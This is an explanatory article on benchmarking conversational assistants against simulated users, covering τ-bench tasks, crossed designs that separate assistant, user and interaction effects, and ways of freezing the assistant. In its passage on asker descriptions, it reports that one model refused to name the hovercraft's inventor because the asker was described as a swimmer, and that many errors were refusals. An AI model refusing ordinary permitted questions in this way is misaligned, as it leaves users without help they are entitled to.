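# Testing one assistant against different simulated users: how to separate the effects of the two sides

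## Background: a conversation score is produced by two models

A conversational AI system books a flight or sorts out a returned parcel over several turns, by asking questions, looking things up and reacting to the answers. This is awkward to test with the fixed list of questions used in older benchmarks, because a list cannot supply an order number when the system asks for one or turn down an offer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that interactive evaluation needs a counterpart who sets goals, gives context and reacts. In most current benchmarks of this kind, a second language model plays that part.

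The *assistant* is the model under evaluation, with its prompt, tools and settings. Many papers call it the agent. The *simulated user* is the other model, which has its own instructions and plays the person talking to the assistant. Papers also call it a user proxy or user simulator. A *trajectory* is the full record of one conversation, including tool calls, and the *task reward* is the automatic score for whether the assistant completed the task.

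Real people could play the user, but Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, call live experiments prohibitively expensive and add that they expose customers to an unvetted system. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people for *Lost in Simulation* and expected each participant to need 35 to 40 minutes for four customer-service tasks. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) paid about six cents per task for a simulated user and about nine cents for an assistant, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or roughly $40 for one pass over all 279 tasks.

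Logs of old conversations are even cheaper, but every customer message in a log was written in reply to an earlier assistant. If the new assistant asks a question the old one never asked, the log contains no reply. Logs also give different models different situations, which is why Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, preferred a simulated user working from a set scenario.

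### One τ-bench task, step by step

Most of this research uses τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks from June 2024. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The airline's mock database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The assistant has six tools for reading these records and six for changing them, and its prompt contains the airline's policy. The simulated user has neither the policy nor the tools. Its prompt contains private instructions that describe a customer's goal and constraints, and it gets information about the database only from the assistant's messages.

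In one airline conversation, the assistant's prompt gives the time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and the simulated user asks to change a flight. The assistant uses a tool to fetch the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket bought at 6 p.m. the day before. The policy allows no changes to such a ticket, and a customer may cancel it only within 24 hours of booking. Twenty-one hours have passed, so the assistant explains that it cannot change the flight but can cancel it and book another. The simulated user then asks only for the cancellation. The assistant calls the cancellation tool, which changes the reservation's status in the database to "cancelled".

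A program then scores the conversation. According to Seshadri and colleagues, the assistant passes if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome stored with the task and its messages contain every piece of information the task requires. The program checks for this information by matching strings of text. The score gives no partial credit and ignores how the simulated user behaved. Suppose the stored outcome is only a cancellation, but the simulated user had accepted the offer of a new booking. The database would then contain an extra reservation, and the assistant would fail even though it did what the simulated user asked.

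The designers guard against this by writing private instructions that leave only one path to the solution, but this works only if the simulated user follows them. Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played both sides. They found mistakes by the simulated user in 47 of 100 airline conversations and 20 of 50 retail ones. Most did no harm to the task, but in 13 of the airline conversations and 6 of the retail ones the mistake made success impossible, for instance because the simulated user stated a wish that contradicted its own goal. The assistant therefore could not have passed in roughly one conversation in eight. Sierra, the company whose researchers built τ-bench, acknowledges in its post *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* that error-prone simulators make it hard to tell an assistant's mistakes from noise in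 the simulation.

### Letting the user act

τ²-bench, which the same company released in June 2025, changed what the user can do. In τ-bench the user only talks. In technical support the customer has to do things as well, such as restarting a phone, and the person at the other end cannot do them on the customer's behalf. Barres and colleagues therefore added a telecom domain in which the simulated user holds a mock phone, with its own database and thirty tools. If mobile data has stopped working, the assistant can look up the account and switch on roaming from its side. To find out whether the phone is in airplane mode it has to ask. The simulated user then calls a tool, gets back a readable status line and reports it.

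A generator builds the tasks from small parts. Each part has a function that breaks something (turn airplane mode on), one or more tool calls that repair it, and an assertion about the final state (the phone's service is connected). The generator combines parts, then verifies that the full set of repairs solves the task and that no smaller set of them does. This yields 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. In this domain only the assertions determine the task reward, so an assistant that identifies the right fix but fails to get the user to carry it out scores zero.

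A simulated user that reads its phone's status from a tool has less opportunity to make it up. The annotators found errors in 8 of 50 telecom conversations and 20 of 50 retail conversations, and Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to telecom's more constrained environment. That explanation is plausible for errors overall, but task-ruining errors occurred in only 3 telecom conversations and 6 retail ones, too few to conclude much. The two domains also differ in their tasks and policies, as well as in the user's tools.

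The same paper also tested the assistant without a user. In this "no-user" mode, the assistant received a written ticket describing the problem and controlled every tool itself, including the phone's. Going from that mode to the normal one cut the success rate by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 points for o4-mini, another OpenAI model from that spring. The normal mode also took away direct control of the phone and the ticket's description of what would count as success, so the drops don't isolate the effect of one particular user. They do show that a large part of a telecom score depends on an exchange between two parties, only one of which is being evaluated.

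Sierra's *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* introduces the current version, τ³-bench, which corrects tasks in the airline, retail and telecom domains. Barres dates the benchmark's release to 18 March 2026.

### The two sides in one formula

The dependence between the two parties has a compact mathematical form. Write u₁ for the user's first message, a₁ for the assistant's first response, and so on up to turn T, and let hₜ stand for the history at turn t, everything exchanged before that turn began. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the probability of a trajectory τ (here the Greek letter means a conversation, not the benchmark) as

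$$\Pr(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(u_t \mid h_t)\times\pi(a_t \mid h_t,u_t)$$

In words: take the probability that the user writes this message, given everything that came before. Multiply it by the probability that the assistant responds in this way, given the same history plus the new message. Do that for every turn and multiply the results together. P describes the user and π, the assistant's *policy*, describes how the assistant responds. For a conversation of two turns the product has four factors:

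$$P(u_1)\;\pi(a_1 \mid u_1)\;P(u_2 \mid u_1,a_1)\;\pi(a_2 \mid u_1,a_1,u_2)$$

The third factor describes the user's behavior, but it is conditioned on the assistant's first response. The fourth describes the assistant's behavior and depends on both user messages. From the second turn on, everything each side writes is therefore influenced by the other.

The formula slightly simplifies what happens in a benchmark. A simulated user's messages also depend on its private instructions, and in τ-bench only the assistant sees the results of tool calls, so the two sides respond to different views of the same conversation. Each side's messages still depend on the other's.

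A benchmark score is the average task reward over the trajectories that the two models produce together, and it can change substantially while π stays the same. For example, a hypothetical assistant might complete a return in 80% of conversations where the customer opens with the order number, and in 50% of those where it has to ask for the number. With a simulated user that opens with the number 90% of the time, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 77%. With one that does so 20% of the time, the score is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 56%. The assistant would respond identically to any given history in both tests, but the second user more often leads it into histories it handles badly. Another assistant that succeeds 70% of the time in both cases would score lower than the first assistant with the first user and higher with the second, which is an example of what statisticians call interaction.

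The assistant also influences the user. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe support logs in which an annotator has labelled some customers "easily frustrated". If the assistant in those logs caused the frustration by giving unhelpful answers, the label wrongly attributes it to the customers' temperament. Someone who read only the customers' messages could not detect this error.

### Fixing the user, or fixing the assistant

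Most benchmarks hold the user's influence constant. ImpactBench, published in October 2026, is a careful example. It tests whether AI models support or undermine the wellbeing of the people who talk to them, using simulated conversations of up to six turns and a third model as judge. To choose one model to simulate the user throughout the benchmark, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried six candidates on ten scenarios. Five experts, who did not know which model was which, rated how realistic each simulated person was from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 5 came first, with a standardised score of 0.42, and Grok 4.3 came second, with 0.04. Claude Sonnet 5 then simulated the user in 48,540 conversations with ten assistants, using the same prompt templates and settings.

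Because the simulated user was the same throughout, the differences between the ten scores reflect, apart from chance, differences between the assistants when they talk to Claude Sonnet 5 as the user. The experts rated Claude Sonnet 5 as the candidate most like a person, but their ratings don't show how the ten scores would have changed if Grok 4.3 had played the user instead. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the ten assistants, so in a tenth of the conversations it was talking to a copy of itself.

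In the fixed-assistant design, the experimenter instead keeps the assistant, tasks and scoring the same and replaces the simulated user. τ-bench suits this design because its simulated user can be removed without changing the assistant or the reward function, which is partly why Zhou and colleagues chose it for their study. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant, used four models in turn as the simulated user, and found that success rates differed by up to nine percentage points.

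ImpactBench itself includes a small experiment of this sort. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran the simulated user with and without its instructions to press for a failure, on 48 scenarios and three of the assistants. The rate of detected failures was 39.8% with the instructions and 35.9% without, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to 12.0 points, so it is unclear whether the pressure mattered. In τ²-bench, assistants did better with a friendly office administrator persona than with an anxious retired librarian, but this was not quite the same kind of experiment. Barres and colleagues randomly assigned each task a single persona, so the two customers brought different problems, which may explain some of the gap.

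Researchers were swapping simulated users long before language models could play them. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed testing spoken dialogue systems with a statistical user, essentially a table that gave the probability of each reply to each system action and kept no memory of earlier turns. Later designs gave the user a goal and some record of what it had already said. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young reviewed these models in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005) and found that simple statistics could still distinguish their dialogues from real ones. Much of the later work judged simulators by the systems they helped to train. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) argues that this was the only fair comparison with the dominant simulator of the time. In *How to Build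 User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019), Shi, Qian and colleagues built six simulators as a common set for comparing dialogue systems. However, training a new system for each simulator changes both sides at once. The closest precedent for the fixed-assistant design is an experiment by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They trained one flight-booking strategy with each of three simulated users, then tested the finished strategies on all three users. The strategy trained with the 1997-style table scored 129.9 on that user, well above the 108.2 of the best handcrafted system, but 62.9 on the most sophisticated of the three users. The three strategies were statistically indistinguishable when tested only on the table.

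## What a fixed-assistant comparison estimates

The 62.9 in that experiment belongs to a pairing: one strategy talking to one simulated user. To divide such a score between the two sides, suppose that every assistant meets every simulated user on the same tasks, which is a *crossed design*. Write Sᵢⱼ for the expected score of assistant i with user j, meaning the average over an unlimited number of repetitions. The score then splits into four parts:

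$$S_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_{ij}$$

The grand mean μ is the average expected score over all pairings. The assistant term αᵢ is assistant i's average over all users minus μ, and the user term βⱼ is user j's average over all assistants minus μ. The sum of these three numbers is a prediction for the pairing, and the interaction term γᵢⱼ is the pairing's expected score minus that prediction.

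A fixed-assistant comparison subtracts one user's score from another's at the same assistant:

$$S_{i1}-S_{i2}=(\beta_1-\beta_2)+(\gamma_{i1}-\gamma_{i2})$$

The grand mean and the assistant term occur in both scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The strength of this design is that the assistant's average quality does not affect the result. But the difference in user terms and the difference in interaction terms both remain, and the experiment measures only their sum, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

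### An invented example

Suppose assistant A scores 80 with user 1 and 60 with user 2, while assistant B scores 70 and 66. The four scores average 69. Assistant A averages 70 and assistant B averages 68, so their terms are +1 and −1. User 1 averages 75 and user 2 averages 63, so their terms are +6 and −6. Adding the terms for assistant A and user 1 to the overall average gives 69 + 1 + 6 = 76. The actual score is 80, so the interaction is +4. The same subtraction gives the other three interactions.

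| Pairing | Grand mean | Assistant term | User term | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with user 1 | 69 | +1 | +6 | +4 | 80 |
| A with user 2 | 69 | +1 | −6 | −4 | 60 |
| B with user 1 | 69 | −1 | +6 | −4 | 70 |
| B with user 2 | 69 | −1 | −6 | +4 | 66 |

The user-side effect is 20 points with assistant A and 4 points with assistant B, an average of 12. The user terms account for the 12-point average, and the interaction adds 8 points at A and subtracts 8 at B. The interaction also changes which assistant scores higher. A leads B by 10 points with user 1 and trails by 6 with user 2, although their averages differ by only 2 points.

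If we test only assistant A, its scores of 80 with user 1 and 60 with user 2 fit two explanations equally well. User 1 might raise every assistant's score by 20 points relative to user 2, or the two users might be equally easy on average and A might work unusually well with user 1.

The split also depends on which assistants the researcher averages over. If an assistant C that scores 65 with both users is added, the average user-side effect falls from 12 points to 8, and the interaction's share of the 20 points at A rises from 8 to 12, although nothing about A or the two users has changed. "The effect of the user" is an average over some set of assistants, so a study should name the set.

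Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose a change of user raises a weak assistant's success rate from 50% to 80% and a strong one's from 80% to 94%. In percentage points the effects are 30 and 14, which is an interaction. In odds (successes per failure), the change multiplies both assistants' results by about four, and the interaction disappears. Some interactions arise only because a strong assistant has little room to improve. The interaction between A and B would remain on any scale that preserves the order of the scores, because a different assistant does better with each user.

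### Why more tasks do not help

In practice a score is an average over a limited number of tasks and runs. For run r of task k, the result of one conversation is

$$Y_{ijkr}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_{ij}+\delta_k+(\alpha\delta)_{ik}+(\beta\delta)_{jk}+(\gamma\delta)_{ijk}+\varepsilon_{ijkr}$$

Here δₖ describes how easy the task is. The next two terms allow for tasks that suit one assistant or one user, and (γδ)ᵢⱼₖ allows for a task that suits one pairing. The last term, ε, is the chance variation between repeated runs of the same pairing on the same task. With only one run of each combination of assistant, user and task, (γδ)ᵢⱼₖ can't be distinguished from ε.

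If both users face the same tasks with the same assistant, the difficulty of the tasks and the assistant's particular strengths cancel in the comparison. The remaining task terms and the chance variation average out as the researcher adds tasks. The difference γᵢ₁ − γᵢ₂ does not shrink, because it is the same on every task. With a hundred thousand tasks, the researcher could measure the 20 points at A very precisely but still could not tell how they divide into 12 and 8.

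In educational measurement, *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, concerns how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to other conditions the researcher would have accepted. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, considers an essay exam with many students and several raters but only one topic. Each mark mixes a student's general writing ability with how well that topic suits the student. Brennan calls this "the problem of one". Larger samples and replications don't solve it, because they contain the same mixture. A further study, even a smaller one, does help if the same students write on at least two topics.

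Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the resulting limit on benchmarks in which one language model grades the answers of others. Using a single judge in these benchmarks causes the same problem as using a single assistant here. Anand collected 350,000 judgments from nine judge models and calculated how reliable a benchmark with one judge could become, on a scale where 1 means that only real differences between the tested systems affect their ranking. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.60, even with unlimited questions. It was about 0.80 when the judge was drawn only from the six current models. In another test, where the judges chose between two answers instead of grading each one, the ceiling was 0.986. An interaction can thus be a serious obstacle or a negligible one, depending on the models and the scoring, so its size has to be measured.

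Whether the interaction counts as an error also depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how much its own assistant's score depends on the simulated user can take the 20 points as its answer, interaction included. The interaction becomes an error when someone claims that the 20 points hold for assistants in general. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the difference with artificial data in which three language models rate 120 texts by learners of English. The ratings have a reliability of 0.93 if the three models represent language models in general, and 0.98 if they are the only ones of interest. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for claims about those three models.

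### The same problem in pairs of people

Psychologists use the two-way formula for pairs of people. Ann may trust Ben because everyone in their group is trusting, because she trusts most people, because most people trust him, or because of something particular to the two of them. The *social relations model*, which Kenny (2021) recalls developing with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s, has a term for each of these possibilities. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* defines the term for what is particular to the pair as the interaction of the two people, so it corresponds to γ.

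Locke (2016) explains in *Social Relations Model* that estimating the terms separately requires several people to each interact with several others. One way to do this is a block design, in which every member of one group meets every member of another. A crossed design of assistants and simulated users has this structure. Locke also points out that measuring each pair only once leaves the relationship effect mixed with random error. The analogy is limited because the social relations model treats its participants as a random sample of a population, and the few language models a researcher picks for a study are hardly a random sample.

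Psychotherapy is closer to the fixed-assistant design, because one therapist sees many clients and each client usually sees one therapist. In *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, van Benthem, Spijkerman and colleagues (2025) had 203 young clients and their 61 therapists rate their working relationship after the first session. Consistent differences between therapists explained only 0.8% of the variance in the clients' ratings. The other 99.2% reflected both how favorably each client would rate any therapist and how that client got on with their own therapist. The study could not separate these two effects because each client rated only one therapist.

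The 99.2% can't be attributed to the clients alone, because every relationship in it includes a therapist. Kenny, Kashy and Cook (2006), in *Dyadic Data Analysis*, use the term *pseudo-unilaterality* for the error of treating a measurement of a pair as if it described only one of its members. Researchers who work with simulated users can avoid this error more easily than therapists can, because a simulated user can start the same task afresh with another assistant, while a client can have only one first session.

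### Fixing the assistant or fixing its replies

A fixed assistant keeps the same policy π, but its replies still change with the messages it receives. The *total effect* of exchanging the users includes these changes. With R for the task reward, and P₁ and P₂ for the behavior of the two users, it is

$$E[R\mid P_1,\pi]-E[R\mid P_2,\pi]$$

where E stands for the expected value. A researcher could instead fix the replies themselves, so that both users receive the same list of replies, ā = (a₁, …, a_T), whatever they write. The effect with replies held constant is

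$$E[R\mid P_1,\bar a]-E[R\mid P_2,\bar a]$$

Fixing the assistant's replies removes its reaction to the user, so the comparison measures only the difference the users make when they face the same assistant messages. In causal inference this is called a controlled direct effect. The total effect, which includes the assistant's reaction, is the right quantity for someone who wants to know how a benchmark score would change with a different simulated user, or how an assistant would cope with a different kind of customer.

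In τ-bench, the simulated user can only talk, so it affects the score only through the assistant's behavior. If the assistant's messages and tool calls are the same with two different users, the score is the same, unless one of the users ends the conversation early. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the user can also affect the score directly, because two users who receive the same instruction to turn off airplane mode may not both do it.

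Fixed replies are more useful for studying the users' own behavior. If two users receive the same question and only one of them gives its order number, the assistant cannot have caused the difference. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of simulated users for coding assistants, tests both how closely a simulated user's messages match those of the real user in a recorded session and how the simulated user responds when a different assistant takes over. The second test revealed a problem that would not have appeared with the recorded replies alone. Once the new assistant departed from the recording, one of the simulators, SWE-Together, had no suitable scripted message, so it mostly accepted whatever the assistant did.

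Assistants' replies change with the user, sometimes considerably. In conversations with GPT-4o, Seshadri and colleagues found expressions such as "please", "thank you" and apologies in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of human participants' turns. GPT-4o used them in 52.0% of its turns with simulated users and 41.1% with people. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), coding sessions were often one and a half to two times as long with GPT-5.5 as the user as with Claude Opus 4.7, because GPT-5.5 tended to reveal its requirements over more turns. A comparison with fixed replies would exclude the extra work the assistants did as a result.

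### Is the effect of the user "agent-agnostic"?

In an appendix, Seshadri and colleagues argue that using GPT-4o as the assistant throughout lets them attribute differences in performance to the simulated users. Another assistant might have a different success rate, but they consider their questions about whether user simulation is robust, valid and fair to be "agent-agnostic". They acknowledge, both there and in the paper's limitations, that they cannot assess whether the problems with user simulation vary between assistants of different capabilities.

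The argument is right about the success rate. If another assistant is better or worse overall, αᵢ changes, but it cancels in the difference between the two users. The interaction doesn't cancel, so the argument holds only if γᵢ₁ − γᵢ₂ is small compared with β₁ − β₂ for assistants in general. An experiment with one assistant cannot test this.

One of the paper's conclusions holds without the premise. If changing the simulated user moves even one assistant's score by nine points, benchmark designers can't assume that the choice of user is harmless. Applying the detailed results to other assistants does require the premise. GPT-4o completed 75.9% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user and 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, but another assistant might show a smaller gap or do better with Sonnet 3.7. The finding that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks also depends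 on GPT-4o, which played both sides in the runs that determined which tasks were hard.

For some faults in a simulated user, the interaction between user and assistant may be small. A user that asks for the wrong product will usually make the task fail whichever assistant handles the request. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), which kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the pass rate was about 52 points lower on average in conversations where the user deviated from its goal. I would not expect the effects of tone, or of the order in which a user gives information, to be as consistent across assistants, because they change the outcome only through how the assistant reacts.

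Seshadri and colleagues themselves suggest a possible interaction, in which evaluations may be more stable when the assistant and user models are closely aligned. GPT-4o's success rate varied least between runs when GPT-4o also played the user, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 for the other three users. Three runs per user are weak evidence, but such an effect would depend on which assistant and user are paired, so it could not be agent-agnostic.

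With GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the average task reward in *UserProxyBench* ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated user. *BizAgentBench* (2026) used Qwen3.8-27B as the assistant and found only a small spread across simulated users. The two assistants may have reacted differently to the change of user, but the users and tasks also differed between the experiments, so the difference in spread can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

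*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested several assistants with three user models and found that the assistants ranked in the same order with all three. But changing the user from Claude to Qwen lowered the weakest assistant's success rate from 13% to 11%, a drop of 2 points, and raised the strongest assistant's from 26% to 44%, a gain of 18 points.

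## Holding the assistant fixed

When one assistant's score falls by 2 points and another's rises by 18 after the simulated user is changed, the new user explains these differences only if nothing else in the test changed. Using the same assistant model with both users is not enough, because its prompt, tools and settings can change too.

### What to freeze

| Keep the same | What can go wrong otherwise |
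|---|---|
| Model version | The provider replaces the model between runs, and the second user talks to a different assistant. |
| System prompt | A new instruction makes the assistant react more or less strongly to the user. |
| Tools | With an extra lookup tool, the assistant no longer has to ask for an order number, and a reticent user does less harm. |
| Reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before replying) | The assistant does better because it computes more, and the user gets the credit. |
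| Sampling settings (how random the choice of words is) | Scores vary more with one user than with the other. |
| Turn limit | A lower limit cuts off a user that gives information slowly. |
| Environment state | One user's cancellation is still in the database when the next user asks for it. |
| Scoring | A stricter grader lowers one user's scores. |

The assistant's system prompt can determine whether a user-side effect appears. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed a one-sentence description of an invented asker before factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one correct answer each, a description unrelated to the question changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy by 22% of its original value. Adding a two-sentence system prompt that asked for objective, accurate and concise answers reduced the change to 0.3%. For the older Claude Sonnet 3, the same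 prompt reduced it only from 89% to 58%.

Researchers control most of the items in the table, but many models run only on their makers' servers, where the version behind a short name can change. For example, a post in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* says that "gpt-4-turbo" is an alias for a version dated 9 April 2024. If a provider redirects an alias, the assistant changes without any change to the researcher's code. Researchers can prevent this by using and recording the dated name.

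Holding the assistant fixed does not stop its maker from retiring the model. Seshadri and colleagues considered Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the original τ-bench paper had used, but Anthropic retired it in October 2025. Developers had ten weeks' notice, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The researchers chose GPT-4o, which came out a month before τ-bench, so its original training could not have included the tasks.

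Some of the models used in the experiment are being retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the simulated users, in February 2026 and has scheduled the retirement of another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 30 November. A thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date of GPT-4o, the assistant throughout the experiment. After a shutdown, OpenAI no longer accepts requests for the model through its standard API. Anyone who then wants to add a fifth user will need a new assistant, and won't be able to rerun all four original users with it because two of them will have been retired.

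Testing one user in spring and another in autumn is risky because the model may change in between without any announcement. Running all the users in the same few days, and alternating between them, spreads any such change across all of them. Using an open-weight assistant is safer still, because anyone can download and keep its files.

### A frozen model still adapts

Freezing everything in the table fixes the assistant's policy π but not its replies, which still depend on the user in several ways.

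The tone of a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put 570 multiple-choice questions to four models in seven tones, from flattery to death threats, and repeated the test ten times. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst tones was 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 for GPT-4o, 11.1 for GPT-5-nano and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The direction of the effect also depended on the model, since threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest accuracy and GPT-5-nano its lowest. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also finds no stable relationship between tone and performance.

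The large gaps come from flattery, threats and insults, which a simulated customer rarely uses. Across the four milder tones, from very polite to rude, no model's accuracy varied by more than 3 points. The models also answered single questions with one letter, so the assistant could not say more to one user than to another.

The same assistant can respond differently to different users. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) simulated 18,000 conversations in which an assistant helps someone follow a recipe, using five kinds of user and three small open-weight assistants. For each step of the recipe, DeepSeek-8B wrote about 43 words to a user that mostly gave curt commands such as "next" and 77 to one that asked engaged questions. Depending on the assistant, the engaged user received 21% to 38% more pieces of information than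 the curt one. Some of this gap may come from the number of questions asked, since a user could ask up to two per step or move on sooner.

Assistants also pick up the user's vocabulary. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations and calculated, for each of 100 common nouns,

$$P(\text{reply has the noun}\mid\text{previous message has it})-P(\text{reply has the noun})$$

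In English, the average was 0.44 for ChatGPT and 0.14 for the people talking to it. Both sides have to repeat some nouns to stay on topic, but ChatGPT followed its partner about three times as closely. The data come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may differ.

What users reveal about themselves can affect accuracy as well as style. Akpinar and colleagues found that, even with the system prompt in place, Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 53% of a set of biomedical questions correctly when given no information about the asker and 44% when given a description unrelated to the question. Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy fell from 40% to 18%. Many of the errors were refusals. When the asker was described as a competitive swimmer, one model declined to name the inventor of the hovercraft because the question had nothing to do with swimming. Askers with a low reading level received simpler language and,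 from some models, less accurate answers. The more capable models generally varied less. All the models tested are at least a year and a half old.

A user's opinions can also make an assistant less accurate. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that stating the user's opinion lowered accuracy on philosophy questions by an average of 14 percentage points, ranging from 2 to 30 across models. Adding personal details about the user made little further difference. A simulated user that volunteers its own guesses may therefore lower an assistant's score even when it plays its role well.

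The total effect of changing the user includes all these reactions. To exclude some of them, a researcher has to restrict the assistant's replies. The three degrees of restriction are free replies, a shared opening and a script.

### Free replies

In the loosest design, only the items in the table are fixed, and every conversation starts with no earlier messages. Seshadri and colleagues' comparison of four user models and the cooking experiment both used this design. It measures the total effect from the user's first message onward, so a difference could have arisen at any point in the conversation.

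Two users may also receive different first replies to the same request, because the model's output is partly random. If one reply contains a mistake, the conversations diverge before either user has done anything different.

### A shared opening

To prevent this, a researcher can save one opening message and the assistant's first reply to it, and let every user continue from there. In the notation of the previous section, the comparison becomes

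$$E[R\mid P_1,\pi,u_1,a_1]-E[R\mid P_2,\pi,u_1,a_1]$$

where u₁ and a₁ are the same text in both terms. The assistant replies freely from its second turn on, so the result still includes its reactions to everything the users write after the opening.

A shared opening also removes any real difference in how the users begin. In the invented example of a product return, the scores differed only because one user opened with the order number more often, so a shared opening would eliminate the gap. The design works well for studying how users follow up but poorly for studying how they make their first request.

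*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 assistants on 806 tasks in health consultation, coding, mathematics tutoring, finance, customer service and travel planning. A language model, usually GPT-6 Luna, plays the users, and private instructions give it a persona, such as a patient who is short of time and reluctant to share details. A neutral user with the same facts but no persona serves as the reference. In the five domains other than mathematics, the persona conversations for a task continue from a shared opening, which consists of a saved question and reply and the results of any tools the assistant has already used. In mathematics, each simulated student writes its own opening, so the comparison is between free replies.

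The table gives task scores, from 0 to 100, for the five domains the researchers compared on this measure. Each user has an average score over all 20 assistants, and the middle column shows the difference between the highest and lowest of these averages.

| Domain | Gap between users, all assistants | Example of a large gap within one assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 7.0 | GPT-6 Sol: 47.7 and 36.1 |
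| Coding | 8.1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93.0 and 76.0 |
| Mathematics | 1.6 | GPT-5.5, proofs only: 86.2 and 69.0 |
| Finance | 3.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 48.3 and 40.7 |
| Customer service | 9.0 | GPT-6 Astra: 94.7 and 72.0 |

The examples on the right are not typical, because Deng and colleagues picked them for their large gaps. Each persona also usually had only one conversation per task. GPT-5.5's gap on proofs is five problems out of 29. Across mathematics, the largest gap within one assistant was 8.0 points, for Grok 4.6, and its 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 16.9, so it could be due to chance. The coding gaps are probably inflated too, because the researchers chose 54 of the 100 problems on the basis that a persona and the neutral user had produced different results on them in earlier runs.

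The evidence for the health result is much stronger. The assistant plays a doctor, and its score is the share of relevant questions and topics that the consultation covers. All 20 assistants scored higher with an informed patient who volunteers information than with a private, hurried patient who knows little about medicine. The average difference over 3,887 pairs of conversations was 7.1 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 7.8. Both conversations in a pair had the same medical case, opening and first reply. The share of the facts of the case that came out was also 15.9 points higher with the informed patient, which probably explains much of the gap in coverage.

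The two patients differ in several traits, so the experiment can't show which one matters. Initial trust in the doctor seems to matter little, since personas that differed only in that trait had average scores within about 0.2 points of each other. The effect of switching patients depended on the assistant, ranging from about 2 points for MiniMax M3 to nearly 12 for GPT-6 Sol.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an even larger gap, of more than 12 points. However, the supporting models, which play the users and grade the conversations, were configured differently for the two personas, and some of the gap could come from that change. Without Opus, the average gap across assistants falls from 7.1 to 6.8 points. Opus also ran at high reasoning effort in every domain except mathematics, so comparing its health and mathematics gaps would mix the effect of the subject with that of reasoning effort.

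The coding gap is mostly the loss associated with one demanding persona, a professional who wants detailed explanations and typed, modular code. The coding score was 81.4 with this persona and 88.5 with the neutral user, while the other five personas came within 3 points of the neutral user's score. The professional's requests had mixed effects. Claude Fable 5.1 introduced a bug when the professional asked it to reorganize a program, but in another conversation the professional's challenge to a proof led the assistant to find and correct an error.

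A scoring rule can favor some users even when it is the same for all of them. In finance, the neutral user stopped after the shared first reply in 60% of conversations, while users with a persona did so in 7%. The rubric gives credit for some items if the assistant covers them in any reply, so a longer conversation offers more chances to score. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the personas' 1.9-point average advantage over the neutral user to these items.

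### Scripted replies

The strictest design also keeps the assistant from reacting to the simulated users. The researcher fixes the conversation up to a certain point, has each simulated user write the next message, and stops. This compares a single factor of the trajectory formula, P₁(u₂ | u₁, a₁) against P₂(u₂ | u₁, a₁). No task is completed, so there is no task reward.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, built two such probes, each with 2,000 items, to compare UserLM-8b with ordinary assistant models instructed to act as users. They had trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 real conversations to write the user's side.

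One probe tests whether the simulator keeps to the role of a user. The user opens with a multiple-choice question, such as one about the nickname of the monster in *Beauty and the Beast*. GPT-4o is instructed to write a reply in which the assistant is unsure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator fails if its next message names one or two of the choices, which counts as an attempt to answer. In the other probe, the user asks a factual question and the assistant, again unsure, proposes a different topic. The simulator passes if GPT-4o judges that it declined the new topic and stuck to its original question.

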